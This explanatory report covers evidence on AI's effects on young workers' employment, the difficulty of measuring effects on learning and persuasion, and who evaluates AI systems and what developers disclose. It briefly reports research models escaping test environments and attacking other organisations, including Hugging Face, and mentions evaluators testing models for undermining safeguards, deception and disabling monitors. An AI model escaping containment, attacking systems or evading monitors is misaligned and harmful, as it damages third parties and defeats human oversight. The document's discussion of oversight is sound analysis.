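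About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI eliminated almost a fifth of these jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. The exposed occupations hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss them more often than before.

Employment fell most where people use AI to automate work. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automated use of Claude was one standard deviation higher. Use that complements workers was not significantly related to young people's employment, and it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates know, while it complements knowledge that comes from experience.

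### Interest rates, hiring booms and education

Other things happened at about the same time. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people about to graduate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. For this they used firms with records since 2018. The table gives the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth:

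| Allowing for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Allowing for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result, but the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Leaving out computer occupations also hardly changes the result, which is evidence that a slump confined to technology jobs doesn't explain it. The evidence on remote work conflicts. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the relationship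 between AI exposure and employment.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half, but this result is also the hardest to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, up to late 2022, only reversed the boom. The end of the boom can't easily explain the other 17, which came later.

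It is less certain that the ADP firms represent the country. They are larger than average and include more manufacturing. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points (interval −5.5 to +1.1) in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes part of this discrepancy to recent changes to the survey's weights. It also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis. It describes the findings as early indicators and doesn't claim that AI caused the gap.

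The payroll data are good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind at these firms. AI probably contributed, since the gap has kept growing and is largest where people automate work. But the results for education and the national survey leave a lot of doubt about how much it contributed and how large the gap is elsewhere.

### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

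A more direct test is whether the firms that use AI are the ones that have stopped hiring young people. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived.

By December 2024, average earnings and hours had hardly changed. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. If AI were replacing beginners directly, their employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

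The comparison could still miss an effect of AI. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40% of workers had used one for work, which makes the two groups more alike. A firm that has not adopted AI may also hold off hiring because it expects to need fewer beginners, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents became common, so they don't show the effect of today's models.

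French results resemble the Danish ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

A much larger study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), does find a change at companies that adopted AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter if its advertisements mentioned work with generative AI, then looked at its affiliates abroad. This helps because a head office's decision to use AI is less likely to depend on hiring conditions in each affiliate's country.

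Junior employees became a smaller share of staff at these affiliates than at comparable ones, mainly because the number of senior employees grew. If an office with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires ten more seniors, the junior share falls from 40% to 36% without any junior losing a job. A falling junior share alone is therefore poor evidence of displacement, though it could still mean that new openings go to experienced people.

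### Unemployment in 2026

If AI were putting many people out of work, unemployment should rise faster in the occupations most exposed to it. Anthropic's labour-market study used the monthly US Current Population Survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose jobs had no measured exposure. The gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a rise in unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but not a small effect.

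The study also found that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Hiring can slow without raising measured unemployment in those occupations, because graduates who have never worked have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and because some young people return to school or stop looking for work.

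In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment from June to August 2026 among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer with previous summers. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. When they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, the rate was nearly two points higher, but they still found no significant rise.

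This evidence is newer than the Danish study, and it counts strongly against a sudden collapse in work for graduates. It doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is employed and still adds to the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to follow individual graduates and record what they studied, which jobs they applied for and what they earn.

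Other recent results also point to small effects overall. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign of an effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs in California among workers with degrees whose jobs are exposed to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job losses using the state's unemployment insurance claims, which may reveal such changes sooner than a national survey.

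### Tracing effects on learning and persuasion

Employment is one of the easier effects to trace, because governments have recorded jobs and wages for decades. Studies of other effects would also need a baseline from before people used AI, a comparison group, and data on people who don't use it.

Suppose a country's exam results fall after pupils start using chatbots. Results may already have been falling because of the pandemic, so researchers need several years of earlier scores. They could then introduce an AI tutor in a random half of schools and compare the two groups' results in an exam taken without AI. Pupils at the other schools would probably use chatbots at home, so the researchers would also have to record which pupils used which AI tools. They should also test pupils who never use AI, because teachers may change lessons and homework for the whole class.

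Persuasion is harder to trace because an election happens only once. Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot about the candidates, and it moves 2% of them from one candidate to the other. That changes 0.2% of votes and shifts the gap between the candidates by 0.4 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 3 points for a poll of 1,000 people. An experiment could detect the effect on individual users, but not what happens when they talk to their friends or when campaigns change their tactics. To detect those wider effects, researchers would have to vary access to the chatbot between whole towns and study everyone in them.

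Claims that AI had no effect need the same evidence as claims that it had one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that predictions of AI manipulating elections have not come true. People would probably have noticed a dramatic effect, but without a comparison group nobody can rule out a smaller one that could still change a close result.

Some harms are easier to trace because AI leaves evidence in each case. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Researchers can link a deepfake to the software that made it without a control group, but they would need one to learn how much abuse AI added, because people could fake such pictures with older software.

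### Findings that would favour each side

Newer Danish records would help to show whether AI caused the fall in young people's employment. If hiring of beginners had fallen much more by 2026 at workplaces that adopted AI than at similar ones that didn't, the evidence that AI was a cause would be far stronger. If hiring had fallen equally at both and then recovered when the wider economy did, other causes would look more likely.

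Neither result would settle whether capability measures can forecast social change. The case that they can would be stronger if occupations began to change soon after models became able to do their work, in roughly the order the tests predicted, and in countries with very different laws and employers. If the same models had very different effects across countries or industries, or if large improvements in AI led to little change for years, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

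Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They think large effects require such abilities but do not always follow from them. They accept that their view will face a harder test once models have these abilities, and say they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

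Both sides could publish forecasts for each occupation now, one using capability scores alone and the other adding data on adoption, regulation and how firms organise their work. In three years, researchers could check both against payroll and tax records. If the extra data hardly improved the forecasts, a government could plan around capability tests. If the data improved them a lot, it would do better to spend money on measuring what firms do with AI.

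## Who should evaluate, and what must be disclosed?

Researchers can check a forecast of AI's effect on jobs against payroll and tax records. For many other claims about AI, the companies that build the systems hold the evidence and decide who sees it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the security researcher Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

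Developers know their systems best and have the staff and computing to test them, but they can lose customers over bad results. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. Independent organisations have less to lose from a bad result, but they need the company's permission to see anything unreleased, and some also depend on its money. Governments can handle classified information about weapons and pass laws that compel disclosure, but they can be secretive too. The US government, for example, has a framework for evaluating which advanced models companies can release. It handed over 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, and *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says almost nobody knows what the framework contains.

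Better methods don't help much if a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with its old one on 20 tests, and publishes only the results where the new one is significantly better. If the two are equally good, each test will show a significant improvement by chance about 2.5% of the time, so the company has about a 40% chance of finding at least one improvement to announce (1 − 0.975^20). The error bars on the published result would be correct, and a reader would have to know about the other tests to spot the problem.

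Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that auditors could have access but no good methods. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because nobody has settled how to measure that risk and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

### What developers leave out of their reports

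Developers' own reports show what they disclose voluntarily. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored these on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues proposed for a base system, from bias to the work of the people who label data and screen content. A report scored 0 on a category if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

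Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for third-party studies and leaderboards on each subject, so a researcher who had never studied bias wouldn't be in the sample, while a developer who never mentioned it scored 0. If 70% of developers' reports ignored a category and the other 30% were as detailed as the third-party work, developers would average only 0.79 (0.3 × 2.64). But omitted categories don't explain the whole gap, because few developers reached the top score in any category and some gave only vague mentions.

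Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Some companies used to report more. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest one. Average scores for environmental costs fell from around 2 in mid-2022 to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also report a decline for bias, but that trend is less clear because the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the last two quarters they covered.

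Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) mentioned data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. Outsiders who can use a chatbot can test it for bias, but they can't find out how many people labelled its training data, in which countries or for what pay unless the company tells them. The same is true of much of the information on energy use and costs.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. A third said companies paid attention to toxic content because they feared for their reputations. Several interviewees also gave practical reasons for the gaps, saying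 that good tests for most of these subjects don't exist. One said computing suppliers wouldn't reveal where their data centres were, which makes it hard to estimate the environmental effect of the power they use.

Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports. Environmental reporting fell even though developers had already shown they could provide it, so difficulty alone can't explain the decline.

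The scores measure how detailed a report is, so a company could get the full 3 for thoroughly describing its accuracy on BBQ, even though that test may measure reading ability as much as fairness. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as inequality and changes in employment, because these depend on how people use a model. Reporting on those effects may well be even thinner, but the study can't show that.

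### Evaluators inside the companies

The study also excluded joint work between developers and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, because that work dealt with other subjects, such as biological weapons. In those areas, companies have recently begun to let outsiders in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to see a model too late, often just before its public release. By then a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company. Tests of the finished model also couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development.

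On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

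Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access as well. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their agreements are narrower than the promise:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
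- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to study whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

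Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks Goodfire's looks much like contract work. He also quotes Apollo Research's interview terms, under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

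Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values those conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

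All four assessors are studying how models behave or how well the company controls them. None of the announced projects covers moderators' pay, energy use or what happens to pupils who use ChatGPT. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from CDT, a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public.

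### Why developers keep some evidence back

Developers have several reasons for limiting what evaluators publish. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable if it has a fixed limit. Security researchers have long given software companies a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it.

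Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

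Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give it to the committee, and White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

The right to publish conclusions has some value, since METR published an estimate that caused alarm, and Anthropic couldn't stop it from doing so. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw that evidence might have reached a different estimate, and readers can't check whether that is so.

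Anthropic's reason is also hard to assess from outside. If the details would help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, the public may be better off without them, but the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business. Someone without a commercial stake, such as a government institute with security clearance, could read the full version and decide which redactions the public interest requires. Under its agreement, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a weaker check because the committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the same organisation.

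Evaluators need some privacy as well. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that evaluations are hard to trust if evaluators have no privacy from the developer. For example, a developer that can read an evaluator's private questions could train its next model on them.

### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that companies' promises of access lead to useful results. An evaluator can see everything a company has and still learn little. Suppose the clinic chain gives an inspector every conversation its chatbot has had, but never recorded what happened to the patients. Even with complete access, the inspector couldn't tell whether patients were harmed. Similarly, METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and still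 doubted the company's methods.

Access to an AI system produces evidence when an evaluator uses it to test a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model is safe" is too vague to test this way, but an evaluator could test "Our monitors catch at least 90% of attempts to disable them" by staging 200 attempts and counting how many the monitors catch. If they caught only 150, or 75%, the claim would almost certainly be false. The evaluator could publish those numbers without describing how the monitors work, and a second team could repeat the test. EconoTimes similarly quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

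Cotra's objection still applies to the hardest risks. Staged attempts show how monitors handle the tricks evaluators think of, but a more capable model may use others. This is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that people outside a small group of auditors can look for what they have missed.

### The EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to evaluate their models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that could pose a "systemic risk". Developers who sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, which may include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and uplift studies. The evaluations must be free of serious methodological flaws,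 reproducible, and informative about how the model behaves outside the test.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

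The Code covers only some of AI's effects on society. It requires developers to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last includes attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, so a developer would have to consider election propaganda. Developers must also look for other severe risks to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But a slow decline in the hiring of young programmers, or in what pupils learn, might never count as a systemic risk from one company's model. A separate transparency chapter asks developers to record how much energy they used for training. They give this figure to regulators on request, so it wouldn't necessarily fill the gap that Reuel and colleagues found in public reports.

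In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to manage its own risks, are due by 31 January 2027.

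The companies will therefore have auditors a month before they have minimum standards for those auditors to apply. This needn't matter if the auditors spend that month learning how the companies work, but it would matter a lot if the companies chose auditors who expected easy standards. Even a strict audit of internal controls would reveal little about what happens to a company's users, or to people whose employers adopt its models.

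### Which problem would each proposal solve?

A shared reporting format would make omissions easier to see. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every audit report state who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A reader may never notice that a 200-page report omits moderation labour, but would easily see a blank under that heading on a standard form. Reuel and colleagues also recommend templates, but warn that highlighting gaps could lead companies to comply superficially and that extra requirements could burden small developers.

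A company that offers a safe harbour promises not to sue or ban researchers who look for faults in good faith. This would help outsiders who can already test a product but fear the consequences, such as people who check chatbots for bias or wrong voting advice. The EU's Code contains a promise of this kind for independent evaluators. Reuel and colleagues also use the term for protecting developers, who might report more about bias if an honest disclosure couldn't be used against them in court. Neither kind would force a company to reveal how much energy it uses or what it pays its data workers.

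Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on industry money. It could also pay for tests of less popular models, since third parties now mostly study well-known American and Chinese ones. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, with no auditor dependent on any single funder. Companies would submit a model at least a week before release, and the auditor would commit in advance to publishing the results. That commitment would prevent a company from running 20 tests and publishing only the favorable results, provided the company also had to choose the tests before it saw any results.

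Even evaluators whose funding is independent of developers depend on them for access to models. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators are in effect subordinate to the developers whose models they need to use. An evaluator who expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to go easy on the developer. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, because the developer couldn't shut the evaluator out over a harsh report.

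Under accreditation, a public body would check auditors' skills and their independence from the company, and could withdraw its approval. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have serious gaps because they don't cover recent employment at the company, past consulting or pending job offers, and they allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

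Financial auditing had some of these problems, and lawmakers addressed part of them after the Enron scandal. Since 2002, an American accounting firm generally can't audit a company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would be easy to write, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to develop. Until AI has comparable standards, accreditation could lend official authority to judgements that rest mostly on an auditor's opinion.

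None of these proposals would by itself reveal the facts that only developers have. To obtain those, Reuel and colleagues want laws that require disclosure and shared systems for securely reporting energy and computing use. The case for starting with energy and labour is fairly strong, because developers have published energy figures before, any company that pays data workers can count them, and neither number would help someone build a weapon.
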